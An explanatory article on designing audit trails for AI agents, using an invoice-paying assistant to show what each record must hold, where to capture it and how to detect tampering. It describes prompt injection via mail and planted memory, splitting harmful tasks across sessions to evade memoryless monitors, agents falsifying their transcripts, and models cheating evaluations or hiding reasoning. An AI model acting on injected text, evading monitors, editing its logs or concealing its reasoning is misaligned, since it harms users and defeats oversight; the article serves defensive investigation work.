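# Audit logs of AI agent actions: investigating incidents and detecting slow attacks

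## What an agent audit trail is for, and why slow attacks escape live monitoring

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, in a loop of reading, deciding and calling tools. Its audit trail is the retained, protected sequence of records from which someone can later reconstruct what it did. The term comes from ordinary computer security, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines an audit trail as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct the events "surrounding or leading to" an operation. For an agent, the events leading to an action matter most, because the agent picks its next action from the text it has just received. A bank statement can show that a payment went out, but to find out why the agent made it, an investigator needs the mail, notes and instructions the model had at that moment.

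A second use of audit trails is to find slow attacks, in which someone divides the work over many sessions, days, accounts or agents so that each part looks harmless. A check that covers only one session at a time will tend to pass every part.

### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a small firm has an AI assistant that reads incoming mail and pays the invoices in it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent works step by step. When a supplier's mail arrives, the program around the model, called the harness, starts and assembles the context, which is everything the model receives before its next step: the owner's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, notes saved earlier, and the mail itself. The model responds with a tool call, a request for software to do something, here to look up the supplier's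 bank details. The harness carries out the lookup, adds the result to the list of messages and runs the model again on the longer list. A second tool call pays the invoice. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit, and the owner receives a short confirmation.

That run is one session. When it ends, the harness normally clears the context, but the payment remains at the bank, the mail remains in the mailbox, and any notes the agent saved remain in its long-term memory. The harness may load those notes weeks later.

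The confirmation the owner sees is a poor guide to what happened. The harness records the tool calls, their results and the intermediate reasoning in a transcript, but how much of this reaches the user depends on the channel and the settings. The supplier's mail and the owner's instructions also go into the same list of messages. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted text into a shared context. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. From a record of actions alone, an investigator cannot tell whether the owner ordered a payment or a sentence in a stranger's invoice caused it.

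### Trail, trace and monitor

Most teams that run agents already have debugging traces and real-time monitors, which both resemble an audit trail. Developers use debugging traces to find out why a run failed. A real-time monitor checks a message, an action or a session while it happens and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

A debugging log serves a developer during an incident and contains whatever the programmer chose to emit, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). An audit record serves an auditor, regulator or incident responder, who may arrive long afterwards and have access to only part of the system. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history that may show that a message was sent, but not which user request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted sending it.

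Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Auditable Agents*. An agent queries customer records and sends an e-mail, and the next day the recipient reports that the e-mail disclosed something it should not have. The log records both the query and the e-mail. But suppose a policy check had blocked a first version, the agent had changed the content and tried again, and a person had approved the second attempt. If the log omits those steps, an auditor cannot distinguish an ordinary e-mail from a retry that got round the rule.

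Traces may also be incomplete by design. *Sampling*, part of the documentation for the widely used tracing standard OpenTelemetry, advises that a team does not need to keep all of its traces if most requests succeed at acceptable speed and without errors. This advice suits debugging but not investigations, because the parts of a slow attack are also requests that succeed without errors. If a system keeps a random tenth of its traces, it has a one in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵) of keeping all five sessions of a five-part attack. An audit trail should hold every action that matters to policy and let an investigator distinguish a missing record from a period in which the agent did nothing. The five-plane architecture requires that distinction, because an investigator who mistakes a missing record for inactivity will underestimate what the agent may have done.

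Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) observe in *Agent Flight Recorder* that debugging tools are built for logs that can change and for a single cooperative party that both writes and reads them. An audit trail has to be reliable even when an attacker controls the agent's machine or the operator has a motive to rewrite the history. Cryptography can make later changes visible, but it cannot show that every event reached the recorder, which is why Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals. It also cannot show that entries are accurate if a machine writes them after an attacker has taken it over.

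The difference is easiest to measure in retention. LangSmith, a commercial service for tracing agents, keeps new traces for 14 days by default and upgraded ones for 400 days, then permanently deletes them, according to LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* (2026). Splunk, another vendor, keeps raw traces for 8 days in its observability product, and keeps traces of interest for up to 13 months if someone has viewed them in the interface. Nobody had a reason to open the trace of a slow attack's first part, so Splunk would keep it for only 8 days. Monitors may keep even less. Nian and colleagues note that two published runtime checks, AgentSpec and AGrail, hold a run's history in working memory and store no durable audit record. But keeping everything forever isn't a solution, because a detailed log exposes the private records and credentials of people who have nothing to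 do with any dispute.

### Why a check on one session passes the parts

Live checks on agents are mostly memoryless, as Azarafrooz (2026) puts it in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*. They judge each message without regard to earlier sessions or other agents. In one of Azarafrooz's examples, an agent lists files in one session, reads a configuration in another, summarises credentials in a third and sends a "report" to an outside address in a fourth. In a related five-step version, every step looks like a systems administrator's ordinary work. Splitting an attack into steps in this way also helped the operators of GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, to get past checks on single turns.

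Making a live monitor more sensitive does not solve the problem of slow attacks. Suppose a monitor flags one in a thousand ordinary sessions, and an attack is spread over fifty sessions that the monitor cannot distinguish from ordinary ones. The chance that it flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. An honest user with fifty sessions has the same chance of a false alarm, and lowering the threshold for flagging raises both chances equally. Real attackers seldom disguise every part of an attack this well, but the closer they come, the less useful it is to check each session on its own.

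Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much splitting up a harmful task helps an attacker. They divided two harmful tasks into subtasks and tested nine models over 1,080 runs. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the subtasks were in one prompt, 26% when they were given one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh agent. Refusals also became rarer. For two of the nine models, the split made no meaningful difference. The experiment tested the safeguards that came with the models, with no separate monitor watching the sessions, so the percentages support the mechanism but don't measure how often any monitoring product would miss an attack.

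### Three forms of slow attack

The simplest form needs only one patient user, who collects the parts of something harmful over separate sessions. Piecing together an organisation chart is a harmless example. On Monday someone asks a company's assistant who runs the payments team, on Thursday who reports to her, and the following week who stands in when she is away. A new employee might ask any of these questions, and there is no chain of tool calls to follow. The agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and only the attacker combines the pieces. Isak and Dressman stress that the attacker does the combining, because this leaves the defender with no finished object to inspect. The defender has to reassemble the pieces from records of what each session yielded, grouped by user.

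An outsider can attack without an account by planting content that the agent stores and acts on later. Suppose a newsletter contains the sentence "this reader prefers to pay invoices on the day they arrive". The invoice assistant reads it in early March and saves it as a preference. At the end of the month, in a session that doesn't include the newsletter, it pays a bill three weeks early. A monitor watching that session finds a permitted payment and a stored preference that looks like the owner's own. Besides memory, Azarafrooz lists database rows, shared files and scheduler queues as places where such content can be stored. These often keep no record linking a value to the prompt that produced it.

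Grouping sessions by user does not help here, because the outsider never had a session. The investigator needs provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from and how it reached the agent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tracing the forbidden action back through context assembly and the memory write to the untrusted text the agent had read earlier. This works only if each of those transfers was recorded.

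In the remaining form, one adversary spreads attempts over several accounts or agents. Imagine a shop whose assistant may give each customer one goodwill voucher without asking a person, and a customer who opens six accounts and collects six vouchers. Each account's history looks normal, even in a complete log. Something the accounts share, perhaps a payment card, reveals that they belong to the same customer. The attacks a defender can detect therefore depend on the choice of entity, meaning whatever the defender groups sessions by. Grouping by account would reveal the organisation chart attack but not the voucher one. Isak and Dressman group by a single user ID and assume the attacker does not move between accounts, so their method does not cover this form.

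### Acting on the prompt or on the log

A log doesn't prevent attacks by itself. A correlator, which is a detector that analyzes records from several sessions together, may raise an alert days after stolen money has left the bank. That is too late to stop a single fraudulent transfer, but if an attack has ten parts and the alert comes after the sixth, the defender can still prevent the remaining four.

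Azarafrooz draws a stronger conclusion, that detection belongs at the prompt. Companies usually send their security events to a central store and search it afterwards, and Azarafrooz calls this slow, expensive and architecturally wrong for agents, since an agent's instructions often state the plan in plain language before anything has happened. The argument has a formal version. The attacker's goal G shapes the prompt P, the prompt leads to the execution E, and the execution leaves a log L. Each stage loses something, through refusals, access controls or tools that fail. The data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, then gives

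I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

where I(·;·) is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. No cleverness applied to the log can recover what the earlier stages erased.

The inequality is correct for the log Azarafrooz has in mind, which holds only downstream events such as file writes and network connections. An audit trail that holds the prompts as well as these events contains P, so it reveals at least as much about the goal as the prompt does. The chain also assumes that the goal enters through the prompt. In the newsletter case, the owner's prompts are innocent and the attacker's sentence arrives in the result of a tool call, so a detector that reads prompts would have to treat tool results as inputs too. The argument still holds on timing, because a detector that waits for a nightly search of the log will be late.

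Isak and Dressman object for a different reason. An attacker can easily reframe their stated intent, for instance by claiming to be a student with an assignment, but the outputs and the effects of tool calls are much harder to disguise. Isak and Dressman would track stated intent and these results as separate signals, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the other. The second signal doesn't exist yet when the prompt arrives, so it has to come from records.

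In practice, the two positions can share the same retained state. Azarafrooz proposes a small memory of suspicious fragments, carried from session to session, that a detector consults as new prompts come in. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a similar check on actions. When a pending action triggers a rule, a second model receives the agent's most recent K records and the original task, and returns a verdict that cites the records supporting it. If the verdicts add up to a flag, the system blocks the action, stops the agent and keeps the explanation as an incident report. This check is weak against slow attacks because its window is limited to K records. A preference planted in early March may lie far outside that window by the end of the month, so a live check also needs a longer memory or the results of a correlator that has read the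 full trail.

A check that intercepts every tool call is also well placed to write the protected record of those calls. Nian and colleagues report that their tool, Aegis, did both with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the one to thirty seconds a model typically takes to respond. The developers measured their own product, but the margin is wide.

### The order of work

Building an audit trail starts with the decisions that nobody can fix afterwards, and the first is which fields to record. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant record contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log holds. The next step is to capture those fields at a point the agent cannot alter, then protect the records from later changes and keep them for longer than a slow attack is likely to last. Investigators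 should then practise reconstructing single incidents by hand, because software that correlates records depends on the same links between them that a person follows. The remaining steps are to correlate records across sessions, set the thresholds for raising an alarm, and then run tests with staged attacks mixed into ordinary traffic.

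## Deciding what each record must contain

The fields in each record determine which explanations an investigator can later rule out. Suppose that on 3 June the invoice assistant replaces the bank account number on file for a supplier, Larch Printing, and on 30 June the firm pays £8,400 into the new account. Larch then complains that it has not been paid and has never changed banks. Someone at the firm opens the log for 3 June.

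### A changed bank account, with and without the inputs

A log that covers only actions might hold this record:

- Time: 3 June, 10:14:07 UTC
- Agent and session: invoice-assistant 2.3, session 0603-17
- Tool call: update_payee
- Arguments: Larch Printing, old account ending 9020, new account ending 4471
- Permission decision: allowed
- Result: success

The owner may have asked for the change, a document the assistant read may have contained an instruction to make it (prompt injection), or the model may have made a mistake, such as copying the number from another supplier's invoice. The firm should search for other mail from the same sender if the cause was an injection, and check the assistant's other changes if it was a copying mistake.

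A fuller record adds what the model had received before the call, in order, with the origin of each item:

1. Standing instructions, version 12, from the owner: pay approved invoices, and change payee details only when the owner asks.
2. Descriptions of five tools, from the harness.
3. A saved note, written on 12 May in a session with the owner: Larch Printing sends one invoice a month.
4. A message from the owner at 10:12: process this morning's invoices.
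5. The result of reading the mailbox at 10:13: a mail from an outside address with a Larch invoice and a request to change the account to one ending 4471 before paying.
6. The result of a payee lookup at 10:14: current account ending 9020.

| Explanation | Record without inputs | Record with inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asked for the change | Open | Unlikely, since the owner's only message does not mention bank details |
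| A document prompted it | Open | Likely, since the new number appears only in the outside mail |
| The model made an error | Open | A copying error is unlikely, but the model did act against its standing instructions |

The last two explanations overlap, because the mail contained an instruction and the assistant should not have followed it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as a chain of causes and sorts them into three groups. System factors, such as a missing filter for hostile text, come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the material the agent reads. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The changed account probably involves all three, and each may need a different repair.

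Other inputs would have led to other conclusions. If the owner had written "update Larch's account from their mail", a fraudster would have deceived the owner, and the assistant would have followed a genuine request. If the number ending 4471 had been on another supplier's invoice, a mix-up would be the better explanation. If it appeared nowhere in the inputs, either the model invented it or the record of inputs is incomplete. Even a complete record shows only that the model received the request. To find out whether the request caused the change, an investigator has to run the step again without the mail.

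Public accounts of real cases often lack the same information. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an email with hidden instructions make Copilot disclose confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories what happened, but not exactly how or why Copilot complied. They write that investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text, and the history of changes to Copilot's defences to find out.

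### The fields, by the question each answers

**Who asked, and under whose authority?** The record should identify the person or system whose request started the session, the channel the request came through, and the authority the agent used. The owner may have asked for the invoices, but the assistant may have logged in to the bank with the bookkeeper's credentials. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine warns that shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens make actions difficult to attribute. The record therefore needs to identify both the agent and the person it acts for. Some sessions have no immediate requester. The agents Pirch and colleagues studied, for example, can also start on a timer or when another program calls them. The record should then name the trigger and whoever set it up.

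Each record must identify the agent's configuration as well as its product name, because the model, instructions and tools can all change while the name stays the same. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which defines field names for logging calls to models, has separate fields for the model a program requests and the model that responds. The record also needs the version of the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Ezell and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A log with only the model's version would not have revealed that change.

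The tool list and the policy also need versions. Some of the agents that Pirch and colleagues describe can install "skills", written guidance on how to combine tools, which may include new programs. The tools available at 10:14 may therefore differ from those someone approved at deployment. To allow a later rerun, Ezell and colleagues also want the record to include the settings that affect the model's output, such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the output varies.

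Each action record can hold short version identifiers if a separate ledger records what each version contained. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) proposes such a ledger for the whole life of a model. It links data, training and evaluation runs, and deployments to the approvals and waivers behind them. The firm could use this ledger to find out who approved version 12 of the assistant's instructions, but it would still need the session's inputs to find the mail.

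**What had the agent read, and where did it come from?** Pirch and colleagues write the harness's assembly of the system prompt as

p_s = f(I, M_e, T, S, C_e)

where p_s is the system prompt, I the agent's identity, M_e the memories that the harness retrieves for event e, T the tools, S the skill descriptions and C_e the context of the session. The event itself, such as an incoming mail, becomes the user prompt. The input to any step is the harness's message list as it stood at the time, so the trail should hold M_e as well as the contents of the memory store. A copy of the whole store would not show which notes the model received.

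The recorder should also keep the text that reached the model, which may differ from what the tool returned. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages in the terminal. If the log held only the terminal's full output, an investigator might blame the model for ignoring errors that the harness never passed on.

The record of each item an agent consumes needs a source, a time of arrival and a path, such as "mailbox, outside sender, read by tool call 5". Infosecurity Magazine recommends also recording which agent consumed the item and whether it influenced a decision or entered memory. A recorder can observe most of this directly, but not influence. It should log the item's presence as a fact and keep any judgement about influence in a separate field that names who made the judgement.

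To show exactly what the agent did, the record needs the tool's name and version and the full arguments that the harness sent. If the harness altered the model's request first, the record should also include the original request. These details are easy to miss in practice. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes a reusable logging component that should record every action with its full provenance and the reasons for it, but the paper's sample code for an ordinary entry stores only the time, the session, the function name and a marker that the action is about to run. For the changed account, that entry would contain "update_payee" but not the supplier or either account number.

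**Who or what permitted the action?** A permission field should hold the decision, the rule and its version, the facts the rule used, and the identity of any human approver. It should also show what the approver saw, because a person who clicked "yes" on "Update supplier details?" approved something much vaguer than a person who saw both account numbers. Infosecurity Magazine argues that a policy layer should make and record this decision without relying on the model's own reasoning, and that the evidence should include the permissions in force at that moment.

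*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which every record has a field for whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. A record written afterwards can document what happened, but it cannot prove that a check took place first. The format therefore requires an advance record when a decision ends in a denial or goes to a human. For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, it also requires one for any action that moves money or changes outside data. The trail then holds separate, linked records of the authorisation and the outcome.

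**What changed as a result?** A tool's "success" message doesn't prove that the change was made. For the bank details, the record should include the old and new values and the payee system's transaction number. An investigator can use that number to compare the audit trail with a log outside the agent's control. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

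**What did it save or retrieve from memory?** As with the newsletter's payment preference, the assistant might save Larch's new account number as a note and act on it in a session that doesn't include the mail. To trace the note back to the mail, the investigator needs a record of the memory write that includes the note's text, the session and step, and the model's inputs at that point. The record of each later read should identify that write, and each edit should create a new version so that the old text is kept.

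**Which other agents took part?** If the assistant passes the job to a separate payment agent, the log should record both agents' identities, the task text, the permissions passed with it, and a link between the two sessions. The payment agent receives "update Larch's account to 4471" from another agent inside the firm, so the request looks more trustworthy than it did in a stranger's email. A record of the text's origin has to be passed along with it, or the second agent's log will begin with what looks like an internal instruction.

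### Storing each input once

Keeping full inputs sounds expensive because the context grows as the agent works. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), the context holds 2,000 tokens at the first step and 200,000 at the last. Saving the whole context every time means keeping

2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens.

Most of that is repetition. The session produced only 100 × 2,000 = 200,000 tokens of distinct text, about a fiftieth of the total. For a session with n steps of equal size, saving everything at each step takes (n + 1)/2 times as much storage as saving each item once, so saving each item once helps most in long sessions. At roughly four bytes per token, this session takes about 40 megabytes if everything is saved at each step, or 0.8 megabytes if each item is saved once.

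To store each item once, the harness can file it under its hash, a short fingerprint that it calculates from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. Before each call to the model, the harness does the following:

1. It calculates the hash of every new item, exactly as the model will receive it.
2. It writes the item to a content store unless that hash is already there.
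3. It writes an ordered list of the hashes in the context, with the source and arrival time of each item.
4. It puts the hash of that list in the record of any tool call that follows.

An investigator can reconstruct the model's input by starting from the tool call, finding the list and fetching its items in order. Recalculating the hashes shows whether any stored text has changed, and a hash chain or signature can protect the records that refer to that text.

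The lists themselves take little space. With 32-byte hashes, 100 full lists contain 5,050 hashes, or about 162 kilobytes. If each list instead refers to the previous one and adds one new item, the total falls to roughly 6 kilobytes plus the source details. Many harnesses drop or summarise old messages when the context gets too long, and the recorder then has to write a complete list again. A summary is a new item, and its provenance is the set of messages it replaced.

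Provenance should be in the list rather than in the stored text, because identical text can come from different places. If the owner sends "Pay this invoice today" on Monday and a stranger sends it on Tuesday, the store needs only one copy, but the two lists must show different senders. Details that change, such as the current time, should also be separate items. If the harness inserts the time into a long set of instructions, the hash changes at every call and the store fills with near-identical copies.

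Recording only a hash of a document is much less useful than recording its text. An investigator who has an exact copy of the document can use the hash to confirm that it was in the agent's context, but can't recover the text from the hash if the document is lost. A single hash of the whole context is even less useful, because checking it requires every item in the original order. With a separate hash for each item, an investigator could take a suspicious email from the mail server and search for every session in which an agent read the same text.

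OpenTelemetry recommends a similar arrangement for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, with the content in external storage and references to it in the trace. This also allows tighter control over who can read the content, which will often include personal data. Some agents need less detailed records. Infosecurity Magazine suggests a lower standard of evidence for an agent that summarises public documents than for one that can move money or alter records.

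### Reasoning text as evidence

The transcript may also hold the model's intermediate reasoning. In the invoice case, it might read "The supplier has moved banks, so the account needs updating before payment", and an investigator who saw that would quickly know to check the mail. According to Ezell and colleagues, user prompts and outside material can help to test only for contextual factors, whereas reasoning text can help to test for system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Reasoning text may contain a false assumption or an explicit plan that the actions alone would not reveal. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests.

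The same study shows why a clean reasoning log is weak evidence of good behaviour. When Baker and colleagues put strong training pressure on models' reasoning, for instance by penalising reasoning about cheating, the models could learn to hide the undesirable behaviour. Ezell and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that a model's explicit reasoning does not always match the process behind its answer. These findings don't measure how often the reasoning of deployed agents misleads investigators, but they establish that the reasoning in an unaltered log can omit a cause or give a plausible but wrong account.

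An investigator can treat the assistant's reasoning like a witness statement and check it against other records. If the assistant wrote "The owner asked me to update the account" in its reasoning, the investigator can see from the list of inputs that the owner made no such request. The mail may have caused the change even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. Hostile material can shape the explanation as well as the action, because the model reads it before writing either.

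Reasoning text should have its own field, labeled as model output. If the model's provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, the label should also identify it as a summary. The software that handled the permission decision and the inputs should record both, since a model's account of what it read or was allowed to do cannot replace either record.

### What current formats capture

No common standard yet covers all these fields. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not adopted the draft, and the August 2026 version expires in February 2027.

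OpenTelemetry's conventions have wider backing but are also unfinished. Their status is "Development", and according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* they now have their own repository. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, describes the new repository as still in development too, with content capture still off unless a user opts in. The comparison below uses the conventions for model calls, retrieval and tool execution as published before the move.

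Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* documents a log already in use for an agent that investigates faults in the company's Azure cloud. An international scientific exchange on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced a general principle of auditability for agents, which says that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

| Question | Sharif | OpenTelemetry | Microsoft | Singapore principle |
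|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | No field for the requester | Conversation ID, no field for the requester | Conversation thread, no requester field listed | A related principle on identity covers who authorised the agent |
| Which configuration? | Agent version required, model optional, tool list and configuration hash recommended | Model, with system prompt and tool definitions opt-in | Agent and model IDs | No list of versions |
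| What had it read? | Optional hash | Message history, opt-in | Token count and tool outputs | Inputs |
| Which call? | Tool name and hash of arguments | Tool name, with arguments opt-in | Tool name and arguments | Tool calls and parameters |
| Who permitted it? | Decision, reasons for denial, optional policy reference and human override | No field | Human approval or rejection | No separate item |
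| What changed? | Outcome and hash of the tool's response | Tool result, opt-in | Tool output | Outputs and outcomes |
| What about memory? | No separate record type | Retrieved documents, opt-in | No separate event type | Influence of retrieved information |
| Which handovers? | Recipient and hash of the task | An operation name for invoking an agent | Handoff events | Coherent trails across agents |

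None of the three log formats captures the full preceding inputs by default. OpenTelemetry comes closest if a team switches content capture on, because its message field holds the whole history in the order the model received it. The team still has to check its software's settings, because the conventions allow the software to filter or shorten messages, and they put system instructions and tool definitions in separate fields that also need switching on. The conventions have no field for a message's origin beyond its role, such as user or tool, so recording where the mail came from would require an extra field.

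Microsoft records part of the input indirectly, because its tool records hold the full output, which normally becomes input for the agent's next step. For each model call, the documented fields give token counts (29,828 input tokens in one example) but not the prompt. The log would therefore contain the Larch mail if the assistant fetched it with a tool, but none of the documented fields would contain it if the harness put it directly into the context as the event that started the session.

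Sharif's draft goes furthest on permissions and timing but excludes the text that would explain an action. To protect privacy, records must contain hashes instead of raw inputs and outputs. The draft does not require organisations to keep the originals, and any that do must store them in a separate system, linked by record number. In the draft's example, a payment agent transfers £500 in a session of six records. They include the result of a sanctions check, a confidence score of 0.97 and the version of the payment policy, but the recipient's account appears only within a hash of the arguments. The sanctions check has a hash of its input, but the decision to approve the payment does not.

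The Singapore principle asks developers to capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. It does not define field names or a conformity test, so two companies with incompatible logs could both claim to follow it. It also asks for reasoning traces that cover rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. A developer can record what the model wrote about that influence but, given the evidence on reasoning text, cannot guarantee that the account is complete.

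A team building an audit trail now could use OpenTelemetry's message and tool fields for the content, with each item stored externally under its hash, and Sharif's advance records for permissions. The team would have to add the requester, the origin of each input and the memory writes. As a quick check, Infosecurity Magazine suggests choosing one consequential action that a live agent took last week and trying to explain it from existing records alone. For the invoice assistant, that means tracing the account number ending 4471 back to the email in which it first appeared.

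## Capturing the record where the agent cannot change it

An investigator can't rely on a log that the agent could have rewritten, even if it contains every field they need. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the software that controls access to files runs at the same privilege level as the software that processes input. If the harness saves its transcript as an ordinary file, the only thing protecting that file is a process that also reads emails from strangers. Some agents of this type can modify their own code, which may include the code that writes the log. In real incidents, agents have falsified parts of their own transcripts.

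For this reason, Sharif treats a log that an agent writes about itself as weaker evidence. Under Sharif's draft, the first record of each session should indicate whether the agent or an independent component writes the log. For agents whose identity an outside authority has certified, the draft recommends an independent recorder that signs records with its own key.

### Four places to record

When the invoice assistant changes Larch Printing's account number, the harness sends its request to the payee system, often through a gateway, a server that carries the traffic of many agents. The operating system of the assistant's machine handles the connection. Logs can be kept at the harness, the operating system, the gateway and the payee system, and each log would contain different information.

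The harness is the best place to record the inputs, because it assembles the context. It can also record tool calls that it refused to carry out. It cannot record what another program does once a tool starts it. If the agent runs a script, the harness can record the command and the text the script returned, but not any files the script opened or machines it contacted.

A gateway can record each prompt exactly as the harness sent it, and each tool call before forwarding it. The agent has no login on the gateway, so it can't edit those records. But Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a recorder at the gateway misses any action that bypasses it, such as a local file edit or a direct connection to a service. A firm can prevent some of these bypasses by storing the bank and payee passwords only on the gateway, so that a direct call fails.

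The operating system handles every program start, file access and network connection, including those of a script's child processes, but it has no information about their purpose. A file write looks the same whether the content is a sales report or stolen data, and a connection to the payee system does not show that an account number changed.

The payee system has the most direct evidence of the effect because it made the change. Its records don't show the reason for the request, or any attempts that a policy check blocked before they reached the system.

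| Place | What it captures best | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Inputs, their origin, refused calls | What programs do after a tool starts them | The agent, if it can write to the harness's files or code, and anyone who controls the machine |
| Gateway | Prompts and tool calls as sent | Local actions and traffic that goes round it | The gateway's administrators |
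| Operating system | Programs, files and connections | Purpose, and effects on other machines | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine, including an agent that runs with them |
| Receiving service | The change itself and the login behind it | The reason, and attempts that never arrived | The service's operator, and an agent with an administrator login there |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that an action may involve four distinct entities: the actor that chooses it, the user who wanted it, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. This separation makes it harder to decide whether to allow an action, but it helps auditing because a single intruder is less likely to control every log.

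For an agent that only calls web services, a harness record, a gateway record and the services' own logs are enough. An agent that can run commands on a machine also needs an operating-system recorder. In both cases, the harness should send its records to another machine as it writes them, because only those records show where each input came from.

### Matching model output to system events

A harness log and an operating-system log describe the same action in such different terms that a person would struggle to connect them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that connects them automatically without changing the agent's code. The tool uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system.

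AgentSight collects two streams. It hooks into the encryption library on the agent's machine and copies the prompts and responses in readable form. It also records program starts, file accesses and network connections, and discards those that don't come from the agent or its child processes. It then links a model response to later events using three signals:

- **Process lineage:** the program that acted descends from the agent's own process.
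- **Timing:** the action came within a short window after the response, set at 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response reappears in the system event.

Finally, a second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether the actions fit the task.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on one prompt injection. They told a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then sent a system file listing user accounts to an outside server, disguised as a build step. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model reported an attack with high confidence. A harness log might have recorded only a successful "execute script" call, and a system log only that a program read a file and opened a connection.

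AgentSight added 2.9% to the running time on average, and 4.9% in the worst case, over three coding tasks, each run three times with the tool and three times without. The evidence on detection is much weaker, because one staged attack can't show how many others the tool would miss or how often it would flag legitimate work. Zheng and colleagues claim that the three signals "definitively establish" causation, which is too strong. If an agent schedules a program to run at midnight, the action falls outside the time window, and the program may descend from the system's scheduler instead of the agent. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, so its verdict needs the same caution as the agent's own reasoning.

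### Checking one log against another

Accountants reconcile a firm's books with its bank statement because two parties wrote them separately. The same check works on agents. If the invoice assistant pays a bill, the payment should appear in both the gateway's log and the bank's. A payment that appears in only one of them is a finding, even before anyone knows the reason.

For payments, the firm could do it like this:

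1. The gateway gives each payment request a unique reference, which the bank stores with the transaction.
2. Each night a program takes the bank's list of payments and looks for a gateway record with each reference.
3. For each pair, it compares the receiving account, the amount and the time.
4. It then works in the opposite direction, from the gateway's records to the bank's list.

If the bank lists 41 payments for June and the gateway lists 40, the extra payment may have bypassed the gateway, someone may have made it with a stolen login, or someone may have deleted a gateway record. If the gateway lists a payment that the bank doesn't, the call may have failed, or the gateway's record may be false. If both list the payment but with different account numbers, something changed the request in transit or one log is wrong.

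Some mismatches have harmless causes. A request can time out at the gateway after the bank has carried it out, an automatic retry can create two requests for one payment, and a payment made just before midnight can appear under different dates. The program can wait a day before raising an alarm and count requests with the same reference as one. Clocks also drift, or someone may change them. Sharif suggests comparing the agent's timestamps with those in the tool servers' responses.

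Comparing the two logs is useful only to the extent that they are independent. If the harness supplies the gateway's log entries, the gateway's log is just a copy of the harness's. If one administrator can edit both logs, that person can make them match.

Matching logs also don't mean that the action was right. The gateway and payee system logs would have matched on the change to Larch's account.

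### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Prompts, saved notes and refused calls often exist in only one log, so there may be nothing to reconcile them with. That log needs protection against later changes. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each record carries a fingerprint calculated from its own content and the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

where r_i is record number i, h_i is its fingerprint and H is a hash function. The first record uses an agreed starting value, h_0.

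A toy function makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It starts with h_0 = 0 and computes each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the amount in the new record and keeping the last three digits. Suppose the invoice assistant makes four payments, of £240, £95, £8,400 and £60, and someone later changes the third to £840 to hide its size.

| Record | Original amount | Stored fingerprint | Amount after the edit | Recalculated fingerprint |
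|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £240 | 240 | £240 | 240 |
| 2 | £95 | 775 | £95 | 775 |
| 3 | £8,400 | 825 | £840 | 265 |
| 4 | £60 | 835 | £60 | 915 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 265 for the third record, where the log has 825, so something changed at that point. If the editor also replaces 825 with 265, the third record passes but the fourth fails, because its stored fingerprint was computed from 825. Correcting the fourth fingerprint makes the fifth record fail in the same way, and so on down the log.

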